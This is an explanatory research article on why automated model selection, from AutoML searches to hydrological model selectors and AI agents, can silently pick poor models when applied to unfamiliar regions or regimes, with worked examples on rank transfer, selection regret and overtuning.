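# How automated model selection fails silently in unfamiliar regions and regimes

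## Models, selectors and silent failure

Automated model selection uses software to choose which of several models or methods to apply to a problem. The software usually compares how well the candidates did on existing data and selects the best one. The selected candidate is then used on other data, sometimes from places or conditions that the comparison didn't cover.

Suppose a water agency wants to know the daily flow of every stream in a country, but only some streams have gauges that record it. A program runs a few dozen models at each gauge, compares the simulated flow with the record, and keeps the model with the best score. The agency then applies that model to a stream in another valley, where nobody has measured the flow. The model produces a plausible number for every day. If those numbers are badly wrong, the model's score doesn't change, because it came from the gauged streams,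 and the agency has no record that would reveal the error.

The US National Water Model, which Ogden, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe in *The NextGen Water Resources Modeling Framework*, produces forecasts for more than 3.6 million miles of rivers. The NextGen framework allows different models to run in different places. It divides the contiguous United States into about 800,000 catchments, or basins, each of which is the land that drains to one point on a river. In *Machine Learning for a Heterogeneous Water Modeling Framework*, Frame, Araki and colleagues (2025) count finding the best approach for each region among the most pressing challenges. Most catchments have no gauge, so nobody can calibrate a model there by fitting its parameters to observed data. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023) points out that there is often no way to evaluate a forecast's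 reliability in these ungauged basins either. Water managers still need flow estimates for them to set limits on water use or to size a culvert.

### What the models take in and put out

A rainfall–runoff model turns weather into river flow. The models that Thébault, Knoben and colleagues (2026) use in *Comparing multi-model mosaic and multi-model combination methods to simulate streamflow* calculate daily streamflow from daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that would evaporate and pass through plants if the supply were unlimited). These "bucket" models consist of a few stores of water, with equations for how each one fills and drains. Calibration runs each model up to 10,000 times with different values for its 15 to 20 parameters to find the closest match to the recorded flow. Other rainfall–runoff models are neural networks that learn from many basins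 at once, with fixed attributes such as soil and elevation as extra inputs. For an ungauged basin, hydrologists commonly borrow parameters or training data from similar gauged "donor" basins, which *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* (2026) calls regionalization.

There are many such models because storms turn into streamflow in different ways. On hard or compacted ground, rain falls faster than it can soak in, and the excess runs off the surface. In humid regions with a shallow water table, the rain soaks in, and the storm flow comes from ground that is already saturated. According to Ogden and colleagues, a few parameters are enough to describe either extreme. Layering, frost, ploughing and root channels matter in the soils between these extremes, and hydrology has no comprehensive theory for them. A model that suits one valley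 may therefore represent the wrong processes for the next.

A downscaling model does a similar job for climate. Global climate models typically have a resolution of around 100 km, too coarse to represent the convection behind many extreme downpours. In *RainShift* (Harder, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), the model takes coarse reanalysis data (a reconstruction of past weather), terrain height and a map of land and sea, and learns to predict rainfall on a finer grid, with satellite estimates as the target. This is called statistical downscaling, whereas dynamical downscaling runs a detailed regional climate model inside the coarse one, which takes much more computing.

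An AutoML system sits one level up, since what it puts out is itself a model. It takes in a dataset, a list of learning algorithms and the permitted range of each algorithm's hyperparameters (settings fixed before fitting, such as the depth of a decision tree). *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) gives the standard statement of its task, which in slightly simplified notation is:

(A\*, λ\*) = the pair (A, λ) that minimises L(A with settings λ; D_train, D_valid)

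Here L is a loss, a measure of error. The system fits an algorithm A with settings λ on the training data, measures the loss on the validation data, and repeats this for as many pairs of A and λ as its budget allows. It returns the pair with the lowest loss. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) describes a version that evaluates each pair on several splits of the data and can also search over steps that clean the data beforehand. The formula has no term for the data on which the model will be used.

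### Three kinds of selector

All the cases here have a candidate pool, which is the set of available models or methods, and a selector, which chooses from it. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) defines a selector as a function S that assigns to every problem instance i in a set I an algorithm S(i) from a set A, given a measure m of how well each algorithm does on each instance. An instance might be a river or a table of hospital records. A selector can also choose one algorithm for all the instances, which is a different and simpler problem.

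The most common kind of selector tries each candidate model on data held back from fitting and keeps the one with the best validation score. AutoML works this way. Thébault and colleagues use a similar method to build one of their "mosaics" of models, giving each of 544 US catchments whichever of 78 models scored highest there, but they score the models on the calibration years, the same data used to fit them. Both methods need measured outcomes, so neither can compare models on an ungauged river.

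A selector of the second kind predicts the best method from a description of the problem. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012) traces the idea to a 1976 paper by John Rice, which proposed using measurable features of a problem to find the algorithm that suits it. Frame and colleagues apply it to rivers. They take basins where the scores of four models are known and train a random forest (an average over many decision trees) to predict those scores from catchment attributes. The forest can then estimate each model's score where there is no gauge. In AutoML, this approach is called meta-learning. The software summarises a new dataset in a few statistics, finds similar past datasets and recommends what worked on them. Such a selector can make a fresh choice for an ungauged basin, but the learned link between description and best method has to hold there, in addition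 to the chosen model's own assumptions.

The third kind is an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code and decides how to choose a model. *HydroMind* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent river data and an open research question, and in one configuration a toolkit with 84 built-in hydrological models. The agent decides which models to compare, which years to use for fitting, selection and final evaluation, which score to use, and how large a difference counts as an improvement. The user sets the agent's harness, which is the tools and written instructions around the language model. An agent may run a validation search or a trained predictor as one of its steps. In an ordinary AutoML run, a person fixes the pool, the score and the data split in advance, but an agent makes these choices itself and may get any of them wrong.

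### Two scores for simulated streamflow

Hydrologists mostly score a simulation with one of two formulas. The older is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ (Qsim(t) − Qobs(t))² / Σ (Qobs(t) − Q̄obs)²

Qsim(t) is the simulated flow at time step t, Qobs(t) is the observed flow, and Q̄obs is the mean observed flow. Both sums run over all time steps. The fraction divides the model's squared error by the squared error of a forecast that always predicts the mean flow. An NSE of 1 is a perfect match. At 0 the model does no better than the mean, and below 0 it does worse. The NSE has no lower limit.

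The Kling–Gupta efficiency splits the error into parts:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

Here r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α is the standard deviation of the simulated flow divided by that of the observed flow, and β is the same ratio for the means. A perfect match again gives 1, but 0 has no special meaning. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Technical note*, calculate the KGE of a forecast that always predicts the mean observed flow. A constant flow has no variability, so α = 0. Its mean is correct, so β = 1. The correlation r is undefined but can sensibly be set to 0, which gives KGE = 1 − √2, or about −0.41. A model with a KGE of −0.2 therefore still scores better than the mean.

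The two scores can disagree sharply. Knoben and colleagues add a constant to each day's observed flow. On a steady river, where the standard deviation is 0.28 times the mean, an offset of 39% of the mean gives a KGE of 0.61 and an NSE of −0.95. On a very erratic river, where that ratio is 5, an offset of 97% gives a KGE of 0.03 and an NSE of 0.96. The scores differ because KGE measures the offset relative to the mean flow, while NSE measures it relative to the river's variability. A rival model of the erratic river with the right mean and variability but a correlation of only 0.9 would have an NSE of 0.80 and a KGE of 0.90. Given these two models and the same data, a selector using NSE would choose the offset model, while one using KGE would choose the rival.

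### Regions, regimes and two kinds of shift

A region is a part of the Earth's surface. A regime is a set of conditions under which a system behaves consistently, such as a wet climate or a long drought. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) contrasts a catchment in a rainfall-dominated regime with an arid one, and tracks how the runoff ratio, the share of precipitation that becomes streamflow, varies over time in each. Region and regime can change independently, as when a model is applied to a new region with a familiar regime, or when a river it already covers enters a new regime.

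Both moves can bring distribution shift, a difference between the data used for fitting and selection and the data met in deployment, when the chosen model is in use. Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it should predict. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

A change in the inputs, P(X), is usually called covariate shift, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), is called concept shift (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). If heavy storms become more frequent but a given storm on given ground still produces the same flow, there is only covariate shift. If a town paves the ground, the same storm produces a different flow, which is concept shift. Downscaling into the tropics can involve both, because convection drives rainfall near the equator far more than in Europe or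 North America.

A change in the relation between rainfall and runoff can be hard to see. *A Bayesian Surveillance Model to Track Variable Rainfall-Runoff Responses for Small Watersheds* (2021) places one in 1943 at Fall Creek, in New York State, after which water seems to have travelled through the catchment faster, perhaps because of new paved roads. Plots of summer rainfall and runoff do not reveal the change. Cornell University also moved the rain gauge in June 1943, so the measurements may have changed rather than the creek. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem, since a shift in the data can come from the world or from a fault in the pipeline that delivers the data, and the remedy depends on the cause.

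Sometimes the distinction cannot be drawn. Chen and Xia show that concept shift, as earlier theory defines it, has no fixed value when the old data don't cover the new inputs. If no storm on record exceeded 100 mm in a day, the record has no relation between a 200 mm storm and the flow that follows to compare with the new one. A model will still predict a flow for the larger storm, but the prediction comes from the model's own equations or learned weights, and two models with equal validation scores can predict very different flows.

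### Silent failure

A silent failure is a bad choice or a bad prediction that neither the validation score nor any other output of the selector reveals. Other failures waste time, but people notice them because a program crashes or a simulation returns negative flows or no number at all. For example, Thébault and colleagues dropped some catchments from their comparison partly because of "model failures", and Harder and colleagues report a neural network whose numerical instability made one of its error scores unusable.

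Some failures go unnoticed in deployment for three reasons. First, the validation score is computed before deployment, so later events can't change it. Second, the true outcomes that would expose an error are often missing. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that these outcomes can be expensive to obtain, or unavailable because the model predicts events far in the future. Third, the model's output keeps its usual form even when it is wrong. In image classification, software often accepts confident predictions automatically, so confident errors pass through, as Shin and Kim (2026) observe in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*.

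Monitoring the inputs helps only partly. Many alarms would be false if every change triggered one, because some shifts don't harm the model. And if only the relation between inputs and outcome changes, the inputs look the same as before, and a fixed model keeps returning familiar outputs. Detecting such a change requires some measured outcomes or outside knowledge, such as news of the paving.

Some methods also build in the assumption that the data has not shifted. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies prior-fitted networks, which learn from millions of synthetic tables and then make predictions for a new table in a single pass. In training, the rows with known answers and the rows to predict always come from the same process. The networks are therefore not trained for cases where the two sets of rows come from different processes, and can fail silently in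 those cases.

### A worse model or a wrong choice

Whether a model gets worse in new conditions is a separate question from whether the selector still picks the best model available, but evidence on the first is often mistaken for evidence on the second.

Suppose model A has an NSE of 0.80 on the gauged rivers and model B has 0.75, so the selector picks A. On unfamiliar rivers, A drops to 0.50. If B drops to 0.40 there, A was still the right choice, though it is a poorer model than the agency thought. If B drops only to 0.70, A was the wrong choice. A can also be the wrong choice when both models improve, for example if A rises to 0.85 on easier rivers and B rises to 0.90. A better selector would fix a wrong choice, but if every candidate fails, even a perfect selector can only return the least bad one.

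The two questions also need different data. The first requires running only one model in the new conditions and measuring the outcomes, while the second requires running the whole pool there. The second has the advantage that all the candidates are scored on the same river. A fall in score from one river to another is harder to interpret, because NSE and KGE both depend partly on how variable the flow is.

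Ungauged basins have no flow records to check predictions against, so researchers hide the records of some gauged basins and treat those as ungauged. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) does this on three continents, keeping 10% of the catchments on each out of both training and selection and predicting their flow from attributes alone. Keeping them out of selection matters as much as keeping them out of training, because a basin used to choose a model can't fairly test that choice. But the 68 hidden US basins were drawn at random within classes of snowfall and aridity, so most are similar to some of the basins that remain. The test therefore imitates a missing gauge in familiar conditions. Researchers have to hide a whole region, or all the dry years, to imitate an unfamiliar region or regime.

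Evaluators who have results for every candidate in the pool can compare the selector with a perfect one that always picks the best candidate for each case. Selection regret is the extra loss from the selector's choice compared with that ideal. Rank transfer is the degree to which the candidates' validation ranking holds in deployment.

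## How AutoML picks the wrong model when conditions change

An AutoML search can return the wrong model either because the winner scored well on the validation data by chance or because new conditions change which candidate is best.

### The search step by step

The search starts from the user's list of algorithms and hyperparameter ranges. *Auto-WEKA* (2012), an early system for searching both together, combines them into one space by treating the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter. Many hyperparameters are continuous, so no search can try every combination.

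The software then splits the data. A holdout split sets aside one block of rows, often 20%, for validation. Cross-validation cuts the data into, say, ten folds, fits each candidate ten times, leaving out a different fold for validation each time, and averages the ten scores. This takes more computation, but the result depends less on the luck of one split.

After that, the software fits and scores one candidate at a time, and a search method proposes the next. *Bayesian Optimization for Simultaneous Selection of Machine Learning Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2025) treats this as a black-box problem, because it is hard to write down how the score depends on the algorithm and its settings. Random search picks candidates at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a second, much faster model to the results so far and uses it to predict how untried candidates would score. It then tests a candidate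 that looks promising under this surrogate model and updates the surrogate with the result. The best candidate so far is called the incumbent. When time runs out, the software selects the current incumbent and may refit it on all the data before returning it.

AutoML tools choose models in different ways. According to *Winning by Peeking* (2026), Auto-sklearn starts from settings that worked on earlier datasets and combines several good candidates at the end, while TPOT searches with a genetic algorithm. AutoGluon fits a fixed portfolio of strong models, then trains further models to combine their predictions. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reduces the infinite set of candidates to a finite list and describes each one by its past performance rather than its settings.

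### Measuring a wrong choice

Write h₁, …, h_K for the candidates, L_val for validation loss and L_dep for deployment loss. The selector's choice is:

h_val = the candidate hᵢ that minimises L_val(hᵢ)

Rank transfer is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of losses. If no two candidates tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (K(K² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's rank in validation and its rank in deployment. A value of 1 means that the order is unchanged, and −1 means that it is reversed. Near 0, the validation order carries almost no information about the deployment order. Selection regret compares the choice with the best available candidate:

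regret = L_dep(h_val) − min L_dep(hᵢ)

Suppose the pool has three models, and the selector's choice goes into use in two different places.

| | Validation error | Error in deployment 1 | Error in deployment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Rank transfer | | 1 | −0.5 |
| Regret of choosing A | | 0 | 0.20 |

In deployment 1, every error doubles but the order stays the same, so A is still the right choice. In deployment 2, A falls from first to third, while B and C each move up one place. The squared rank differences are 4, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The regret is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

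The two deployments are equally hard for the pool as a whole, with model errors of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 in both. Picking a model at random would give an average error of 0.50. The selector's reported error is 0.20 in both deployments, but its actual error rises from 0.40 in deployment 1 to 0.60 in deployment 2, going from 0.10 better than a random pick to 0.10 worse.

Evaluators need both measures because rank transfer describes the whole pool of models, while regret describes only the selected model. If the deployment errors of A, B and C were 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50, rank transfer would be 0.5 and regret would be 0. If the errors were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60, rank transfer would still be 0.5, but regret would be 0.10.

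### Overfitting the validation data

A search can also pick the wrong model when conditions haven't changed. A validation score comes from a limited number of rows, so it is partly luck. A search that compares hundreds of candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss tends to keep one whose score was lucky.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measure how much this costs. They follow the incumbents through a search and compare the last one with the best earlier one on separate test data from the same source:

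relative overtuning = (test loss of last incumbent − lowest test loss of any incumbent) / (test loss of first candidate − lowest test loss of any incumbent)

If the first candidate has a test loss of 0.30, a later incumbent reaches 0.24, and the search ends on one with 0.27, the value is 0.03/0.06 = 0.5. The search has lost half of its gain. If the value is above 1, the final choice has a higher test loss than the first candidate, even though its validation score is better.

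They computed this for the search runs in seven published studies. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, 70% had a value below 0.1, and about 10% had a value above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent beat the first candidate by more than 0.001 on the test data, because the ratio is unstable there. The studies differ a lot. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs and had severe cases in over 15%.

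Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 candidates each to find what affects overtuning. More data and repeated cross-validation made it rarer and smaller. It was worse for flexible models such as boosted trees than for a regularised linear model. Longer searches raised the risk, though the effect levelled off. Bayesian optimisation led to slightly more frequent but smaller losses than random search. The researchers also describe an earlier test of Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets, in which validation and test scores generally correlated well but often differed on datasets of 1,000 rows or fewer.

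Comparisons between AutoML tools have a similar problem. *Winning by Peeking* reports that short-budget comparisons give inflated results when tools select models on the test set or time limits aren't enforced. An AI agent that tries many methods and checks each against the same score also risks inflating its results.

More rows and more folds make AutoML less likely to pick a model that scored best by luck. But they only make the estimate of performance under the old conditions more precise, so they don't help when the deployment conditions favour a different candidate.

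### When the ranking survives

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measured rank transfer directly. They trained pools of 48 small neural networks that differed in learning rate, width, depth and two settings that limit overfitting (dropout and weight decay), and scored every network on validation and deployment data. They repeated this with 20 or 30 fresh pools, depending on the task. Every network trained for 100 epochs without early stopping, because early stopping would have let the validation data influence the result a second time.

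The tasks came from biology. Two involved predicting how easily a compound crosses a layer of intestinal cells (Caco2) and how readily it dissolves in fat (Lipophilicity). Both used random splits and "scaffold" splits, in which the test molecules have core structures absent from training. For Lipophilicity, they also built a "mismatch" split in which validation should fail, because the validation molecules resemble the training molecules but the test molecules have new scaffolds.

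In the two protein tasks, the networks predict how well a mutated protein works. In Amylase, the test variants have mutations at different positions from the training variants. In Hydrophobic Core, every test variant works better than any training variant. The last task, GDSC2, is to predict how cancer cells respond to drugs absent from the training data.

On the molecular tasks, rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77. In the mismatch case it was 0.72, so validation still worked even though that case was designed to make it fail. Rank transfer was only 0.19 for the new drugs, 0.01 on Amylase and −0.10 on Hydrophobic Core. The table gives median squared errors, each scaled by the spread of the training data, and excludes networks in which most units had stopped responding.

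| Task | Rank transfer | Chosen by validation | Best in pool | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, mismatch | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.477 | 0.535 |
| GDSC2, new drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.667 | 0.730 |
| Amylase | 0.01 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 2.51 |
| Hydrophobic Core | −0.10 | 22.9 | 20.6 | 23.0 |

On Lipophilicity, selecting a network by validation achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over picking one at random. On Hydrophobic Core it achieved only about 5%, although the pool contained clearly better networks. The best network typically had twice the learning rate of the chosen one, four times the width and less regularisation. The task had moved outside the range of the training data, where different settings worked better.

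The ranking of models therefore often stays largely intact on unfamiliar data. Nagarsekar and colleagues also tested what happens when the shift in molecular features increases step by step. Rank transfer fell from 0.74 with no shift to 0.64 at the most extreme setting for Lipophilicity, and from 0.52 to 0.40 for Caco2. The validation order is imperfect even without a shift, so a rank transfer of 0.72 under mismatch is about as good as normal.

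They also tried to disrupt the ranking on purpose. In the drug task, they moved examples that all the networks predicted poorly into the deployment set and easier ones into validation. Rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 and 0.71 in two repetitions. The networks did poorly on broadly the same examples, so their scores fell together. The researchers acknowledge that this test is circular, because the networks' own errors determine the split, but it shows that harder data doesn't necessarily change the candidates' ranking.

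Increasing the search budget from 8 to 48 trials improved the deployed model only on tasks where the ranking transferred. It did not help on Hydrophobic Core, where Bayesian optimisation ended with a median error of 23.3, against 22.8 for random search.

The pools had only one type of network, and accuracy on the molecular tasks was well below the best published results. Model rankings might change more under a shift in an AutoML pool that mixes trees, linear models and neural networks, since those models extrapolate differently.

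### Why curvature did not repair the choice

If validation data can't be used to rank the candidates, some property of the trained networks might work instead. One popular choice is flatness. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely change its training loss, and researchers have long linked flat minima to good performance on new data. They usually measure flatness using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A large top eigenvalue means the loss rises steeply in some direction.

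Nagarsekar and colleagues tested that eigenvalue and a substitute that takes less compute, the average squared activation of the network's hidden units. The idea for the substitute came from a bound on part of the Hessian. On most tasks the substitute correlated with the generalisation gap, the difference between deployment loss and training loss, but using it to select models didn't reliably give better ones.

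In four comparisons fixed in advance, choosing by flatness score beat choosing by validation on only one task, Amylase. It won there in all 20 repetitions, but its picks were collapsed networks. In the median pick, 99.8% of the hidden units gave zero on every training example checked. Such a network gets an excellent flatness score because it has almost no activations, and it returns nearly the same prediction for every protein. Its squared error was 1.145, the same as always predicting the training mean. The network chosen by validation did worse, with an error of 2.54. But the collapsed network couldn't rank proteins, so it was useless for finding good ones. Once the team removed networks with mostly inactive units, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

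Combining the substitute with validation improved model selection on three of the four tasks but worsened it on Hydrophobic Core, where selection most needed fixing. With collapsed networks removed, only the gain on the Lipophilicity mismatch and the harm on Hydrophobic Core remained significant. Selecting by the top eigenvalue did even worse on Hydrophobic Core, with a median error of 25.3 compared with 23.0 for a random pick. Among networks of the same size on that task, those at sharper minima predicted better.

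A signal can track the gap between training and deployment loss and still pick the wrong model, because deployment loss is training loss plus the gap. Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a training loss of 0.25 and a gap of 0.10. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would select the second network, even if the gap were measured perfectly, but its deployment loss is 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the first.

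One crude rule, picking the network with the fewest parameters, did beat picking by validation performance on Hydrophobic Core. It worked because the smallest networks had effectively random learning rates and regularisation, which happened to be closer to the best values than those of the networks that scored best on validation. Small networks weren't better at the task, since the best networks were wide.

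### Accuracy on the line, and off it

The molecular results fit a wider pattern called "accuracy on the line", in which the accuracy of many models on one dataset often rises in a straight line with their accuracy on another. If every candidate lay exactly on a rising line, rank transfer would be 1 however large the drop in accuracy. Real candidates scatter around the line, so two with nearly equal validation scores can rank in the opposite order on the new data.

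Which model looks best depends on what the user measures. For *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on data in which some groups are rare, such as certain combinations of patient type and diagnosis. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose with average accuracy across equally weighted groups, but fell as worst-case precision rose (precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct). Choosing a model for high worst-case precision therefore tends to mean lower accuracy on the worst-served group, and vice versa.

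They also compared rules for deciding when to stop training. On six datasets, stopping at the best overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 percentage points compared with a perfect rule. On one set of chest X-rays, the reduction was 30.9 points. Stopping at the best accuracy on the worst-predicted class, a different score computed on the same validation data, lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points on average. This rule doesn't require group labels.

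In some cases the ranking of models reverses completely. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) includes a dataset of artificial signals built to show this. The low-frequency part of the signal agrees with the correct label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The high-frequency part agrees 75% of the time in every domain. A model that uses the low frequencies would therefore score about 85% in validation and 10% in deployment, while one that uses the high frequencies would score 75% in both. A selector with validation data from the training domains would choose the low-frequency model. Ordinary training on this dataset reached 9.8% accuracy in the test domain.

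*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a similar problem in benchmark tests with artificial signals, where versions of a model with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain. The paper attributes this to the misleading correlation also being present in the validation set. Such a reversal can happen only if the candidates differ in how much they rely on the correlation that breaks. If they all rely on it equally, they get worse together and their ranking may not change.

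### The split decides what the selector looks for

How the data is split determines what a validation score measures. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises users to decide first what will be new in deployment, such as a patient, a device or a hospital, and to hold out whole units of that kind. Its example is a set of 600 brain recordings from 30 people. If a random split puts recordings from each person on both sides, the score measures how well the model does on people whose recordings were in its training data. Repeating the split many times makes the score more stable, but it still doesn't measure how well the model does on new people.

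| Split | What it holds out | What the chosen model should be good at |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random rows | More cases from the same places and period |
| Grouped | Every row from some patients, hospitals or rivers | New members of the same kind of group |
| Spatial | Every site in some blocks of territory | Places without nearby training sites |
| Temporal | The most recent rows | A later period |

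The same dataset can need different training and test splits, depending on the task. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same bank records. One wants to find past frauds in those records, so a random split is suitable. The other wants to prevent future frauds and needs a split by time. For the second task, a random split would overstate the performance of models that exploit information from the same period as the test data.

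That paper introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 11 models on 142 datasets with random, temporal and grouped splits. On two grouped datasets, its researchers replaced the proper test splits with random ones and compared the model rankings from the two kinds of split. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was only 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, so the wrong test split can change which model appears to be best.

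Changing the inner validation split, which the search uses to tune each model, had a smaller effect. Random inner splits left the ranking of the models the same, but splits that matched the task gave better results on average, and sometimes much better. In the benchmark, tabular foundation models, such as prior-fitted networks, did best on small tables with random splits, but tuned trees and ordinary neural networks beat them on grouped data. A user who picks a default model from a standard benchmark could therefore choose a poor one for a new hospital.

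*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) shows a drawback of splitting data by time. It studies tables in which the test rows are later than all the others. The obvious design is to train on the oldest rows and validate on the newer ones, but choosing the validation rows at random led to better predictions on the later test data. Models that look up similar past cases gained most. They had trailed tree-based models under the time-ordered design, so the choice of split also changed which type of model looked best.

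Cai and Ye give two explanations. A time-ordered split keeps the most recent rows out of training, although these are the most similar to future data. It may also make the test data differ more from the validation data than a random split would, which biases the choice of model. However, the random split was less stable, and they designed a time-based split that performed about as well with less variation.

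This seems to contradict *Beyond IID*, in which splits matched to the task did better. The results probably differ because BeyondArena cuts time into intervals and uses them as cross-validation folds, so most of the fits include the recent rows. A user can also avoid the lag by choosing a model on a time-ordered split and then refitting it on all the data. This is harder with neural networks, because users often need validation data to decide when to stop training.

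### The dispute over validation data

Researchers in image recognition argued over the same issue a few years earlier. In domain generalisation, a model learns from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and must then work in one it has never seen. Many papers claimed progress, but they chose their settings in different ways, and some didn't say how.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare methods fairly. It offers three ways to choose among candidates, and each depends on a different assumption:

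- Training-domain validation holds back part of each training domain and pools these parts. It assumes that the new domain will be similar to the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation omits a whole training domain, scores the candidate on it and repeats this for each domain. It assumes that old and new domains come from a common population.
- Test-domain validation uses labelled data from the new domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't accept it as a benchmark method, because in a real case nobody would have those labels.

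"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports results from 45,900 networks trained on seven datasets. With careful tuning, ordinary training that minimises average error matched or beat methods designed for unfamiliar conditions. The paper warns that differences in tuning might explain results that earlier papers credited to new algorithms. It also argues that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

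*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications, including new hospitals, cameras and countries. Its validation data commonly comes from domains that are in neither the training set nor the test set. The tumour detection dataset, for example, uses three of its five hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing.

Both benchmarks rule out using the test domain for model selection, but they differ on whether a selector should have labelled data from another unfamiliar domain. Such data show how well a candidate performs at a hospital it hasn't seen, which data from the training hospitals can't show. However, a user may not have data from an extra hospital, or may prefer to train on it, and one extra domain may be a poor guide to the next. Leave-one-domain-out validation is a compromise that holds out each domain in turn, but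 it requires many more model fits.

WILDS also overstates how often shifts reduce performance, because it includes only datasets where the drop is substantial. It lists five cases it excluded because the shift did not appreciably affect performance, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps training-domain validation for fair comparison, but doubts that it is the best way to select a model and calls finding a better one a fundamental open problem.

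*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) created unfamiliar data by applying 76 kinds of distortion to ordinary validation images. Choosing between methods on these images gave over 98% of the accuracy that an oracle would reach, a relative improvement of 15.4% over ordinary validation. For choosing a learning rate, the improvement was only 1.6%. Ordinary validation therefore reduced accuracy more when the candidates were different methods than when they were versions of one method, which matters for AutoML because its pools contain both. The approach suits images because a bird can still be labelled correctly after its picture is blurred. With a table of rainfall, it is harder to know whether the recorded flow is still the right answer after the data are distorted.

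### Few direct tests of AutoML tools

Almost all of this evidence comes from pools of models that researchers built themselves. Few studies directly test complete AutoML tools under a change of region or period. The standard AutoML benchmark scores tools by ten-fold cross-validation, and BeyondArena tests tuned models rather than whole tools.

*An AutoML Framework using AutoGluonTS for Forecasting Seasonal Extreme Temperatures* (2025) tried several approaches, chose AutoGluon and used it to forecast extreme temperatures at weather stations in different regions. The forecasts gradually got worse as the test period moved further from the training data. This is evidence about the model's quality, but it doesn't show whether another candidate would have degraded less. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests AI research agents on new hospitals and later periods, concludes that performance under such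 shifts needs to be measured separately.

To measure an AutoML tool's regret, an evaluator could save the test results of every candidate in the search, as Nagarsekar and colleagues did for all 59,712 networks they trained.

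## Choosing a hydrological model from its fit to past records

Hydrology has evidence that is scarce for AutoML tools. Bucket models run quickly, so researchers can calibrate every model in a large pool on hundreds of rivers, keep all the scores, and check the selector's choices on years not used in the selection.

### Building a model from parts

Experts traditionally choose a bucket model's stores and equations by hand. According to *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (2025), these models need little data and are easy to interpret, but their fixed structure limits how well they adapt to different catchments.

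Clark, Slater and colleagues (2008), in *Framework for Understanding Structural Errors (FUSE)*, took four established models apart and made the pieces interchangeable. Every FUSE model has an upper soil layer above the water table and a lower layer below it. The user then makes four main choices:

- how to divide the water in the upper layer into stores (three options)
- how the lower layer stores water and releases it as base flow, the slow flow that keeps a river running between storms (four options)
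- how water percolates from the upper layer to the lower one (three options)
- how to calculate the saturated part of the catchment, where rain runs straight off (three options)

The options are rival equations for the same process. Two of the three for percolation are:

q = k (S / S_max)^c

q = k (F / F_max)^c

Here q is the daily percolation, and calibration sets k and c. S is all the water in the upper layer, while F is only the free water, which the soil can't hold against gravity. In the first equation, drainage continues until the layer is empty, whereas in the second it stops once the free water is gone. But a large c makes drainage from dry soil negligible in the first equation too, so calibration can make the two behave much alike.

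The four choices give 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, but some parts don't work together. For example, the first percolation equation only suits an upper layer with a single store. Clark and colleagues removed the incompatible combinations and kept 79 models.

Clark and colleagues calibrated all 79 models on two rivers. On the French Broad River in North Carolina, the wettest of the 12 basins in their dataset, most models had an NSE close to 0.8. Differences in structure hardly mattered there because the parameters could compensate. On the Guadalupe River in Texas, the driest, scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.65. The best models there made the saturated area depend on the water in the lower layer, but the team had no measurements to show whether the real saturated area behaves like that. None of the 79 models represents rain that falls too fast to soak in, so the equation in the best models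 may just make up for that missing process.

### Searching structures and parameters together

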